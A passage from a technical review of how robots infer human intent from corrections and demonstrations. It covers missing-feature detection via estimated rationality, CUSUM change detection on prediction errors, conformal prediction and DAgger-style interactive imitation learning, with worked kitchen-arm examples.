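The researchers first recorded single corrections from 12 people, with the arm's learning switched off. They asked people to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They then computed what β̂ would have been if the arm's model had included only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature also changed the features that the model did include, so an arm that learned from every push would have learned things that nobody intended.

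In the main study, 12 people aged 18 to 30 corrected a robot arm while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the arm had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each person worked with both an arm that estimated β and one that treated every push as meaningful, and didn't know how either worked.

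The researchers measured how far the features of the arm's actual path were from those of the ideal path. When the arm lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced this error (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two arms did equally well (p = 0.9991). The weights also changed less erratically with estimated β when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025). In a survey, people reported less unintended learning by the arm that estimated β.

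The p-values probably overstate the evidence. Twelve people each did four tasks twice with each of two arms, producing 192 runs, and the main analysis appears to count nearly all of them as independent. For the survey, the paper reports p = 0.0046, but its stated degrees of freedom imply about 0.02. The direction of the results is still convincing because the benefit appeared only where the theory predicted it.

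The benefit is limited. An arm that ignores the resident's push away from her body avoids learning to carry cups lower, but it also doesn't learn to keep away from her, so she will have to push it again tomorrow. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot might ignore such input when it assists someone up close, and stop to ask when it works on a joint task.

### Rich hypothesis spaces can explain almost anything

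Giving the arm more goals to consider leaves fewer missing, but also makes it more likely that a wrong goal fits. In the third kind of demonstration above, people who kept the cup away from their bodies happened to keep it away from the laptop too. The arm then assigned high confidence to the goal of avoiding the laptop, which nobody had in mind.

This can happen quickly in the worked example if we add a goal 3, "keep away from the laptop", which gives C a cost of 0 and A and B a cost of 2 each. After the resident does C once, the arm assigns 68% probability to goal 3, and the probability it assigns to the low β falls from 97% to 50%. After a second C, these probabilities are 86% and 26%. If she meant to protect her jumper, the arm is now confident in the wrong goal, and the larger hypothesis space has hidden the error.

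More input helps only if it is varied. Suppose someone moves the laptop after the first C. The resident's next demonstration again avoids her body, but it now has a cost of 2 under all three goals, while one alternative has a cost of 0 and another a cost of 2. Belief in the low β rises to 95%, and belief in goal 3 drops to 42%. Two demonstrations in different arrangements reveal the problem better than two in the same one. Bobu and colleagues also expect that a robot with a rich hypothesis space will need many diverse inputs, enough that no single wrong goal can explain them all.

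This limit matters more as robots move from a fixed list of goals to an open-ended set. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses large pretrained models to infer goals such as "open the oven", which can change during the interaction. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) infers what a person wants from a vague spoken request and her actions, and *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) also drops the fixed list. A robot with an open-ended set of goals should lack the right one less often. But a language model can suggest a plausible reason for almost any push, so a good fit to one input would be weak evidence that the reason is right.

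### Clumsy users and wrong models of people

A low β means that the person's behaviour looks inefficient under every known goal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether the cause is a missing goal or a wrong model of how people act.

A resident with a tremor might push the cup down with a lot of sideways force, as if she were correcting something else. The researchers fitted step 4 to pushes by their own participants, so an arm with those settings could dismiss many of her corrections. A strong resident could have the same problem, because pushing harder lowers β̂. In the simplified example, a push of 2 down and 0.5 sideways gave a β̂ of 4. Someone who pushes four times as hard in the same direction gets 0.25, because the formula squares the wasted force. The obvious precaution is to calibrate the arm separately for each resident, using a few pushes whose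 purpose she has stated.

The model can also be wrong about competent people because the method judges each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) points out that people often need several pushes to fix a complicated motion, and may make one that achieves little at first because it sets up the next. In the paper's experiments, people conveyed their goals best when the robot considered the whole sequence.

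Estimating β doesn't show whether any of the known explanations is good, because it again only compares them with each other. If the resident does C five times in a row, the arm assigns nearly all its belief to the low β, which describes someone who acts almost at random. But a person choosing at random among three behaviours would produce that run only once in 243 tries. The arm should therefore also check whether the inputs it can't explain vary randomly or share a pattern, which would suggest a new intention.

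*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses scatter in a related way, giving each feature its own β because a person may attend to the cup's angle and forget about the laptop. If she keeps the cup upright in every demonstration but passes the laptop at anything from 10 to 50 cm, the β for the laptop is probably near zero. The arm still cannot determine whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it, because both produce the same data. So it tells her which feature it is uncertain about and requests more demonstrations.

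Merker and colleagues tested these requests with 12 people and a real robot arm, scoring the learned goal on a scale with a range of 1. New demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature and lowered it by 0.018 when it had given no guidance. The gain is small, and because the robot always named the right feature, the study tested people's responses but not errors in detection. The method also needs a list of candidate features and cannot find a goal that depends on anything outside it.

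### Large learned policies

A VLA's closest equivalent to a hypothesis space is the range of behaviour it can produce, since it has no list of goals with cost functions. *PrefPI* (2026) calls this range the policy's effective support and shows why it matters for preferences. If a resident wants cups carried low and the policy never carries one low, none of the clips she chooses from will show what she wants. *PrefPI* addresses this by having her pick the best of each batch and training the policy on her choice before it generates the next batch. *VG-Steer* (2026) notes a related limit on methods that steer a policy while it runs, which change which of its behaviours the policy selects but don't supply a missing skill.

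The limit can also lie in how people communicate with the robot. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied which failures of a fixed VLA a person could correct with one sentence. They ran two VLAs on 90 simulated tasks, using instructions absent from the models' final training stage, and sorted the instructions that led to failures into four types.

| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
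|---|---|---|
| Misread a description such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object although the instruction named it | 25% | 22% |
| Reached the right target but moved too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Finished the first step and abandoned the second | 5% | 7% |

The researchers' correction method can address only the third type. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, turns the sentence into a direction, a rough size and a time window. "More", for example, means 50–80% of the largest step the controller allows. The robot then adds a small movement to the policy's own actions during that window, and the policy still controls the rest of the motion.

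The researchers tested this on a real arm whose base they had moved. When the task was picking up and placing objects, a correction raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials in each of two tests with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 with a new object. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with and without a correction, because the policy never completed more than one step.

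The simulated results were weaker. Corrections rescued 65 of 139 failures on the tasks the models had trained on and 33 of 328 on other tasks. The researchers applied them only after a failure and didn't test how often a second attempt would have succeeded anyway. When they used one correction on all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it rescued 5 of 9 failures but turned 8 of 41 successes into failures.

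Kwon and colleagues connect their findings to Bobu and colleagues' work by arguing that, for most failures, the correction channel cannot represent what the person means, so more feedback won't help. Bobu and colleagues' arm had no goal that matched the person's push. A VLA, by contrast, may well be able to pick up the other bowl, but nobody can express "the other bowl" as a direction, a size and a time. If a resident said "the other bowl" anyway, the language model might translate it into "left, more", and the arm would make the same kind of mistake as the one that learned to carry things lower.

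The study avoided this because one of the researchers sorted the failures by hand and wrote corrections only for the third type. A kitchen arm would have to sort the failures itself. The researchers also wrote all the corrections, so it is unclear how well residents would judge sizes and times.

A general AI model might take over part of the job. GPT-5 mini watched the same videos and rescued none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts each, but it is a small model and the prompt was simple. Kwon and colleagues cite early tests in which the much stronger GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and handled tasks that depend on meaning better than tasks that need precise movement. This suggests that the AI model could identify the right bowl while the person judges how far the arm missed it.

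Research on sharing control with a VLA has paid little attention to whether the policy can explain the user's commands. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's joystick command as a noisy measurement of the action she wants. It combines the command with the range of actions that an unmodified π0.5 would produce, and weights the command using a preset uncertainty. Suppose the policy's sideways speed and the command's error both follow bell curves centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s. If the user steers left at 5 cm/s, the arm moves left at 2.5 cm/s. If she steers at 10 cm/s, it moves at 5 cm/s. The command gets half the weight however badly the policy explains it.

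The same numbers could be used to test whether a known goal explains the command. The two variances add up to 2, so before the command arrives, it should be expected to lie within one standard deviation of zero, about 1.4 cm/s, most of the time. A command of 5 cm/s is 3.5 standard deviations away, which corresponds to a low β. *Assistron* doesn't make this check, and clumsy users would again be a problem if it did. *Adaptor* (2026) reports that people who control robots remotely differ in skill and vary from one attempt to the next, and that their intentions may lie outside the training data.

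*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) comes closer to a working test. It searches for instructions that make a fixed VLA more successful and trains a second model to predict when changing the instruction will help. It then applies conformal prediction, a method that puts a range around a model's output so that the true answer falls inside it at a chosen rate. If the predicted benefit is too uncertain, the robot keeps the original instruction. In familiar environments, this improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on real robots. The paper also notes that some of a VLA's abilities may be impossible to trigger with any instruction. But the test predicts whether the robot will succeed at a task someone has already defined. If a resident asks for something and no rewording helps, the robot still can't tell whether it has misunderstood her or lacks the skill.

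## Detecting a change in behaviour from prediction errors

Checking a person's input against known goals requires a list of goals. A robot that predicts people's movements can make a simpler check, because it can soon measure how wrong each prediction was, without anyone labelling data or pushing the robot. Suppose the kitchen arm predicts where a resident's hand will be in half a second. The prediction error is the distance between that position and where the camera shows the hand half a second later.

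A single prediction error, like a single push, is ambiguous. If a resident on her way to the sink turns round because the phone rings, the error is large, but her usual behaviour has not changed. A lasting change may appear only as a run of errors slightly larger than before.

### Adding up small deviations

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics for this problem. Measurements follow one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards, and the detector should raise an alarm as soon as possible after that moment. The detection delay is the number of measurements between the change and the alarm. The mean time to false alarm is the average number of measurements before the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Researchers use this mean time instead of the probability of a false alarm because, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, that probability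 isn't well defined when the moment of change is unknown but not random.

The standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total W. After each measurement, a simple version updates it by the rule

W ← max(0, W + D − ζ)

and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. D measures how far the latest errors deviate from ordinary ones, and ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With ζ = 0.2 and b = 1, six deviations might go like this:

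| Deviation D | D − ζ | W afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | 1.2 (alarm) |

The last deviation would not have triggered the alarm on its own. If it had come first, W would have risen to 0.5 and then fallen back to zero over the next few ordinary measurements.

The rule resets W to zero because a long quiet period would otherwise delay detection of a later change. Without the reset, 100 deviations of 0.1 would take W down to −10, and deviations averaging 0.6 would then need 28 steps to trigger the alarm instead of three. The allowance ζ has to lie between the typical deviation before the change and the typical deviation after it. W climbs in ordinary conditions if ζ is too low, and hardly climbs after a change if ζ is too high.

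In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) use CUSUM to detect a change too small to see by looking at the data. They generated random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose average rose from 0 to 0.1 after the 500th number. Their version of CUSUM is given the distributions before and after the change. For each number, it adds the logarithm of how many times likelier that number is under the second distribution than under the first. With b = 2, it raised the alarm 60 numbers after the change. With b = 1, it would have detected the change sooner, but it gave a false alarm at the 112th number.

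That was a single run. For b = 1 in this example, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about 90 numbers and a false alarm about every 190. For b = 2, the delay is about 250 and the mean time to false alarm is about 1,040. Raising the threshold always slows detection, because the total takes longer to reach it after a real change. But the delay grows roughly in proportion to b, while the mean time to false alarm eventually grows exponentially, so a slightly slower detector can raise far fewer false alarms.

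### From plain CUSUM to two kinds of ordinary error

Most work on prediction errors concerns cars, which have to forecast where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied CUSUM to the errors of two existing predictors. In one run, they altered the traffic from step 490, and CUSUM raised an alarm at step 504.

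A further comparison set every method to the same mean time to false alarm. On recordings of city traffic, CUSUM took an average of 3 steps to detect the change when given the error distributions before and after it, and 8 when given only their averages and variances. A test that compared each error with a recent moving average took 15 steps, and a chi-square test took 50.

The distribution of errors after a change is seldom known in advance, so Guo and colleagues also tried assuming that the errors keep their usual distribution but shift upwards by a fixed amount. When the real shift was 2.5, assuming a shift of 1 worked, but assuming 5 or 10 failed. If the errors follow a single bell curve, each step adds to W an amount proportional to the error's distance above half the assumed shift, so W tends to climb only if the real shift is more than half the assumed one. It is therefore safer to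 underestimate the shift than to overestimate it.

Prediction errors also vary a lot when nothing is wrong. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a car driving from a busy city centre to an airport. Its errors are high among cyclists and stop-and-go traffic and fall on the motorway, so a threshold that suits one part of the trip is wrong for the other.

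This pattern appeared in three sets of recordings, where errors fell into a low mode and a high mode. The high mode accounted for 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the recordings and the predictor. The number of vehicles, their speed and the look of the scene barely changed when the mode switched, so a detector could not identify the mode from the camera images alone.

Their 2025 detector estimates the current mode from the size of the latest error and keeps a separate total and threshold for each mode. In simulations where the modes persisted for a while before switching, this cut the average delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2. When the mode never switched, the delay fell by only half a step.

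The detector's AUROC was 0.93 with one predictor and 0.95 with the other, but most of its flags were wrong because changes were rare in the test data. Averaged over different sensitivity levels, about 11% of its flags were right with the first predictor and 20% with the second, compared with 5% and 8% for plain CUSUM.

### Comparing pairs of errors

The order of the errors can change even if their sizes don't. Suppose the kitchen arm's errors are about 3 cm when a resident moves steadily and 10 cm when she is busy, and half are of each kind. She usually stays in one mode for a while, so only 15% of errors differ in kind from the one before. Then she starts darting between the stove and the table, and 85% do. Half the errors are still about 3 cm and half about 10 cm, so a detector that tests each error separately can't detect the change.

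Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, therefore compare pairs of successive errors with a reference. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the pairs (previous error, current error) from ordinary data. These form the reference.
2. During use, collect the errors in blocks of 50 and form the pairs in each block.
3. Compute D, the distance between the block's pairs and the reference pairs.
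4. Update W by the rule above and raise an alarm if it exceeds b.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical pairs and approaches 0 for very different ones:

D² = (average similarity within the block) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If the block and the reference have the same distribution, the terms cancel and D is close to 0. D² cannot exceed 2, so a single error, however large, cannot trigger an alarm if b is high enough. This helps when errors are occasionally extreme. When Guo and Su simulated such error distributions, their detector's delay grew by 17–18%, while plain CUSUM's grew by 38–52%.

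They set ζ to 0.05, the average deviation in ordinary traffic. At that value, W does not tend to fall when nothing is wrong, so a cautious designer would set ζ slightly higher.

The table shows results for three sets of recordings. The first number in each cell is the AUROC. The second is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of the altered data.

| Method | NGSIM (US motorways) | nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) | ApolloScape (dense traffic in Beijing) |
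|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame likelihood | 0.71 / 62% | 0.64 / 71% | 0.58 / 78% |
| Plain CUSUM | 0.82 / 44% | 0.76 / 52% | 0.69 / 61% |
| CUSUM with two modes | 0.88 / 36% | 0.82 / 43% | 0.77 / 51% |
| Pairs of errors | 0.93 / 24% | 0.89 / 31% | 0.84 / 39% |

The single-frame method scores each error by how unlikely it is, without using earlier errors. Adding up the evidence accounts for about half the improvement over that method, and the modes and pairs account for the rest. The false alarm rates are still high for everyday use. At this sensitivity, even the best detector flags a quarter of ordinary motorway data.

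Pairs may also cause false alarms. Guo and Su estimate that errors switch mode at 15% of steps when cars follow one another on a motorway, 50% at junctions with traffic lights, and 91% where there are many pedestrians. A car that turns from a junction into a pedestrian area could therefore trigger an alarm even though the traffic in both places is ordinary, especially if its reference data came mostly from other kinds of road. A kitchen arm might do the same when there is a dinner party after a quiet morning.

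The reported delays are also hard to reconcile with the written procedure, which checks for a change only once every 50 errors. In one test, the detector took about 17.5 steps on average, compared with 59 for the single-frame method. Guo and Su mention sliding-window updates when they discuss how much computation the method needs, so their program probably checks more often than every 50 errors.

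### Staged changes and natural ones

Researchers staged all the changes in these driving tests rather than observing them on the road. In the 2026 work, Guo and Su shifted recorded paths by about half a metre on average and never by more than a metre, keeping speeds and accelerations within the usual range. These shifts raised the prediction error by an average of 148%, from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. Staging the changes lets researchers know exactly when each one began, which they need to know to measure the delay in detecting it.

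But the shifts come from a technique for attacking trajectory predictors, so they directly increase the prediction error that the detector monitors. They also begin abruptly. Guo and Su use them to represent snow, sensor failures, emergency vehicles and unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour. The tests therefore show that the detector finds sudden increases in error, but they show little about how well it would handle real snow or a resident whose habits change over a month.

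Natural changes seem harder to detect. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, tested predictors on recordings from cities absent from the training data and on rain, sleet and snow. Their method splits the path observed so far in two, forecasts the second half from the first, and compares the forecast with what happened, so it doesn't have to wait for the future. The score is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the observed path. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method.

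When De Vita and colleagues used the forecasting loss as the score, they got an AUROC of only 0.51, close to chance. CUSUM can accumulate weak evidence, but with evidence this weak and b = 2, it would need nearly 2,000 scenes on average to detect the change, assuming normally distributed scores and independent scenes. Their test scored each ten-second scene separately and used a different measure of error, so it doesn't refute Guo and Su's results. But it suggests that new weather or a new city may not raise prediction errors as clearly as the staged shifts did.

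### What an unnoticed change costs

A robot that misses a change in behaviour keeps planning around the old behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects collisions between two simulated robot arms at a shared table. One arm moved an object while the other helped, competed for the object, blocked the way or stayed almost still. At a random moment, the second arm switched from one of these behaviours to another. Any approach within 10 cm counted as a collision. After the switch, there were 2.34 collisions per episode without detection and 1.11 with detection, averaged across methods.

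The researchers stress how much the detectors differ in speed. Within three steps, their own method detected 86% of the switches and the slowest detected 30%. They report that every detector caught every switch within five steps, or a quarter of a second, but also that a quarter of one slow network's detections took six steps or more. These two claims conflict. Despite the differences in speed, the number of collisions hardly depended on which detector the arm used, ranging from 0.99 to 1.29. In this task, detecting the switch at all mattered much more than detecting it a tenth of a second sooner.

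Naik and colleagues' detector uses prediction errors as one of four signals, and these errors rose to 2.3 times their usual size when behaviour switched. But the detector was trained on labelled examples of the same 12 kinds of switch that appeared in the tests, and residents will change in ways that nobody has labelled.

Some unexpected behaviour does no harm even if the robot misses it. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, simulated a person and a robot reaching for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated person wants a different type of object from the robot's, so the robot can save time by reaching first and letting the person switch. Their method, SLIDE, allows this only while the robot still has a safe way out. The researchers ran 1,000 trials with each of three simulated people:

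| Simulated person | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|
| Switches objects, as in the training data | 1.9% |
| Stubborn: never switches | 1.8% |
| Adversarial: goes for whatever the robot seems to want | 3.8% |

The stubborn person caused no extra collisions because SLIDE plans for every movement that its predictor gives a reasonably high probability, not just the most likely one. Those movements include continuing towards the same mug. In one example, the robot tried to make the person switch, gave up after a few moments and took another bottle. The adversarial person sometimes moved in ways that the predictor had excluded because of its training data, and the collision rate doubled. With 1,000 trials each, a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

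Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to a more cautious controller when predictions get worse, though they didn't test this. A cautious controller that prepared for the worst possible person had collisions in 1.4% of trials with the ordinary simulated person, but took 2.6 seconds per reach instead of 1.9. It would make sense to use it only after an alarm. However, a two-second reach produces few prediction errors to accumulate, so a cumulative rule would probably need several reaches to detect an adversarial partner, and the robot would make the first of them without the extra caution.

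### Learning without an alarm

A robot can also adapt continuously, without having to detect a change. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) presents RILI, a method for a robot that meets the same partner many times. The robot uses its own movements and rewards to estimate the partner's current strategy and the rule for how that strategy changes between rounds. For example, the partner might always do the opposite of what the robot did last time.

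In one test, the robot chased a partner who hid on a circle. It first played 30,000 rounds against about 300 simulated partners, each of whom moved round the circle by a fixed step. Parekh and Losey then asked people online how they would avoid the robot and turned the answers into four new rules, such as moving to the point opposite the robot's last position. The robot's reward dropped when it met partners who followed these rules. Over the next 1,000 rounds, its reward recovered to that of a robot that always knew where the partner was hiding. With two earlier methods, which assume that every partner follows the same rule, the reward recovered only to that of a robot with no model of its partner.

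A thousand rounds would take a long time outside a simulation. If the kitchen arm hands a resident 20 cups a day, it would need 50 days to recover. An arm injury that kept her from moving as usual for six weeks would have healed by then.

The researchers also tested RILI with 11 people, who each chose blocks for a tower while a robot tried to match their choices. The robot had practised with simulated partners and had only 30 rounds with each person. RILI matched more blocks than one of the earlier methods for ten of the 11 people. The other participant happened to use a familiar pattern with the earlier method and an unfamiliar one with RILI. That result is consistent with the drop in the simulation, though one person is weak evidence.

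### The cause of the errors

An alarm based on prediction errors shows that the forecasts have got worse, but not why. The cause may be a change in the person, the weather, the light or a sensor. In De Vita and colleagues' tests, the same score rose for snow and for left turns that they had removed from the training data.

The robot may have caused the change itself. In another of Parekh and Losey's experiments, 22 people played the hiding game against a robot that learned while playing. Towards the end, they hid in the half of the circle nearest the robot's starting point more often when it used RILI than when it used the earlier method, because the robot's behaviour had influenced theirs.

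When a kitchen robot arm's prediction errors rise, the right response depends on the cause. Suppose someone knocks the camera and turns it by two degrees. Objects two metres away then appear about 7 cm out of place. The arm has stored the positions of the cupboards, so the resident's hand appears to miss each door by 7 cm, and the errors rise. If the arm learns this as a new habit, its model of her will be wrong once someone straightens the camera. The camera should be recalibrated instead. If steam on the lens caused the errors, the solution is to wait or wipe the lens. The arm should learn only if the resident's behaviour has really changed.

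Keeping a separate total W for each resident would help the arm to narrow down the cause. If only one total rises, the camera is probably fine, but if they all rise together, the cause is more likely to be something that affects all of them, such as the light or the lens. The arm could also check objects that don't move. If the fridge suddenly appears 7 cm to the left, the camera is the likely cause, since a change in a resident's habits wouldn't have that effect. The driving detectors described above don't make such checks, because they monitor only a single stream of errors.

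Even when the person has changed, the robot can't tell from the size of its errors what she now wants. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, address this for a robot that cooks with someone who may switch recipes halfway through. The robot tracks several possible sequences of the person's actions and checks whether each fits one of its stored policies. After it detects a switch, it ignores actions that belonged to the old recipe and chooses helpful actions that also encourage the person to reveal the new one. With up to 30 recipes, this method found the right goal faster than three others. But it can only choose among stored recipes, so it still can't identify a goal that is missing from them.

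## Adjusting uncertainty when the teacher changes strategy

A teacher's actions can show what the person now wants, which prediction errors alone can't. If a resident guides the kitchen arm to move a cup to the right-hand cupboard, the arm can measure how much her motion differs from the one it planned and keep her motion as a training example. But she does this only occasionally, so the arm has to decide from a few demonstrations whether to ask for more.

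### Learning while a person helps

In interactive imitation learning, the robot acts, a person sometimes supplies the right action, and the policy is retrained on these corrections. Most methods descend from DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to stop errors from building up. A policy trained only on demonstrations learns what to do only in the positions the teacher visited. One mistake takes the robot outside those positions, where it is likely to make more. If the policy errs in a share ε of the teacher's positions, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't build up.

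DAgger works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the robot act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the teacher give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, as long as the teacher could recover from each one within a few steps.

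The method assumes a single teacher whose strategy never changes. If the data contain 300 answers that place a cup 20 cm to the left and 100 newer ones that place it 20 cm to the right, a policy that minimises the squared error will place it at the average, 10 cm to the left, which matches neither the old strategy nor the new one.

Step 3 is also hard on the teacher. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, and that constant labelling exhausts them. Later methods therefore collect fewer answers. In some, the person decides when to take over, but *TimelyDAgger* (2026) points out that she then has to watch the robot continuously. In others, the robot decides when to ask:

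- SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's method, trains a classifier on past answers to predict whether the policy's action would differ from the teacher's by more than a set amount. The teacher is in control whenever the classifier predicts a large gap.
- EnsembleDAgger, from Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), trains several copies of the policy. The robot may act only if the copies agree and their average action is close to the teacher's.
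- LazyDAgger, from Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), starts an intervention in the same way as SafeDAgger. It then measures the real gap between the two actions, and returns control only when that gap is well below the starting threshold.

LazyDAgger uses fewer, longer interventions, which saves time when switching control is slow. If each switch takes as long as five actions and each intervention requires two switches, ten interventions of two actions take the teacher as long as 120 actions, while two interventions of ten actions take as long as 40.

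### Why the copies still agree

Menda and colleagues expect the copies to be close to the teacher's action when they agree, because they should agree only in situations that resemble the training data. This expectation fails when the teacher changes strategy. Suppose three copies would move a cup to the left at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 cm/s, but the resident now wants it to move right at 5 cm/s. The copies' velocities differ by at most 0.2 cm/s, but all are about 10 cm/s from the velocity she wants.

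Comparing their average with her action would reveal the gap, but the arm doesn't have her action when it decides whether to ask for it. A classifier can predict the gap instead, as in SafeDAgger. However, it learned from her old answers, so it will probably predict a small gap.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bases the range it puts around a model's output on how wrong the model has been on other data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as requiring no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. The simplest version has three steps:

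1. Keep some of the teacher's actions out of training, and measure the policy's error on each.
2. Choose a miss rate α, and sort the n errors from smallest to largest. Take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. Put a range of ±q around every new prediction.

With 19 errors and α = 0.1, q is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 3 cm, the arm's uncertainty range for the resident's next action covers everything within 3 cm of the action it predicted.

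This works because a new error from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 18th smallest of the old errors only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. The range therefore contains her action at least 90% of the time even if the policy is poor, though a poor policy makes the range wider.

The 90% rate is an average over all situations. If nine in ten objects are mugs and the rest are teapots, a range that is always right for mugs and always wrong for teapots meets the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the rate for each case without further assumptions.

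The ranking argument also fails when the teacher changes. If the resident's actions are now 8 cm from the arm's predictions, a range of ±3 cm misses all of them and will keep missing them because nothing updates q.

### Widening after a miss, narrowing after a hit

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced an online form, which adjusts the range after every answer. In the version that matters here, q changes by the rule

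q ← q + γ(err − α),

where err is 1 if the teacher's action was outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it was inside (a hit). The step size γ sets how fast the range changes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss adds 0.045 to q and a hit subtracts 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so q holds steady only when one answer in ten is a miss.

This balance doesn't depend on how the data arise, so it holds even if the teacher changes strategy every day. Suppose no error can exceed some limit B. If q rises above B, every answer is a hit and q falls, and if q drops below zero, every answer is a miss and q rises. Since q can't drift far in either direction, its rises and falls nearly cancel over time. After T answers, the miss rate is therefore within (B + γ)/(γT) of α.

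### When the teacher answers only sometimes

The rule needs an answer at every step, but a resident may guide the arm at only one step in ten. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to this case with a method they call intermittent quantile tracking. When there is an answer, the arm applies

q ← q + (γ/p)(err − α),

where p is the probability of getting an answer at that step. Without an answer, q stays the same. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, a miss adds 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and a hit subtracts 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These steps are ten times as large as before, but they occur a tenth as often, so q moves at the same average speed.

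Dividing by p matters most when p varies. Suppose the arm asks at every step near the stove but gets an answer at only one step in ten elsewhere in the kitchen. Dividing by p counts each answer from elsewhere as ten steps. Without the division, steps near the stove would dominate, and the miss rate would be right only for the steps with answers.

If p is constant, dividing by it has the same effect as choosing a larger step size. Zhao and colleagues forecast Amazon's share price while revealing the true price at 10% of time steps. Dividing by p raised the percentage of prices inside the predicted range from 87.6% to 90.3%, but the range's average width grew from 17 to 47. They got identical results when they made the steps ten times as large instead of dividing by p.

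### How ConformalDAgger decides to ask

ConformalDAgger combines this rule with DAgger. At each step, the policy predicts an action and the robot puts an uncertainty range around it. If the range is wider than a threshold τ, the robot asks the teacher to act. Otherwise it acts on its own, though the teacher may still step in. Every answer from the teacher immediately updates the range and goes into the training data. After the episode, the researchers retrain the policy and reset the range to its starting width.

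The step size depends on the largest recent error, so the range can grow quickly after a change. Suppose the kitchen arm sets the step size γ to 0.15 times that error, gets unrequested help at 20% of steps, and asks for help when q exceeds 6 cm. It starts with q = 3 cm and a largest recent error of 4 cm. The resident then adopts a new strategy that puts her actions 8 cm from the arm's predictions.

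Her first answer is a miss and adds (0.6 / 0.2) × 0.9 = 2.7 cm, which brings q to 5.7 cm. Her second adds 5.4 cm because the largest recent error is now 8 cm, bringing q to 11.1 cm. The arm starts asking at every step, so p becomes 1 and each hit narrows the range by only 0.12 cm. The range eventually settles between about 8 and 9 cm. This is still above the threshold, so the arm keeps asking until the episode ends.

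But it started asking only because the resident had stepped in twice without being asked. If she hadn't, q would have stayed at 3 cm.

### The simulated cup

Zhao and colleagues first tested ConformalDAgger on the simulated cup-placing arm described earlier. They trained it on ten demonstrations and ran 15 episodes, retraining the policy after each. The simulated teacher intervened at random at 20% of steps. In the expert-shift condition, the teacher's goal moved in episode 5. The policy's input contained only the arm's recent positions and whether the gripper was open, so only the teacher's answers could reveal the change.

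ConformalDAgger asked for much more help immediately after the teacher changed strategy, while EnsembleDAgger, the standard method in the earlier comparison, hardly reacted. SafeDAgger also asked for less help than ConformalDAgger, and LazyDAgger asked for more. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and fell to 20%. EnsembleDAgger used three standard deviations of the copies' predictions as its range, and its miss rate peaked at 100% and fell to 40%.

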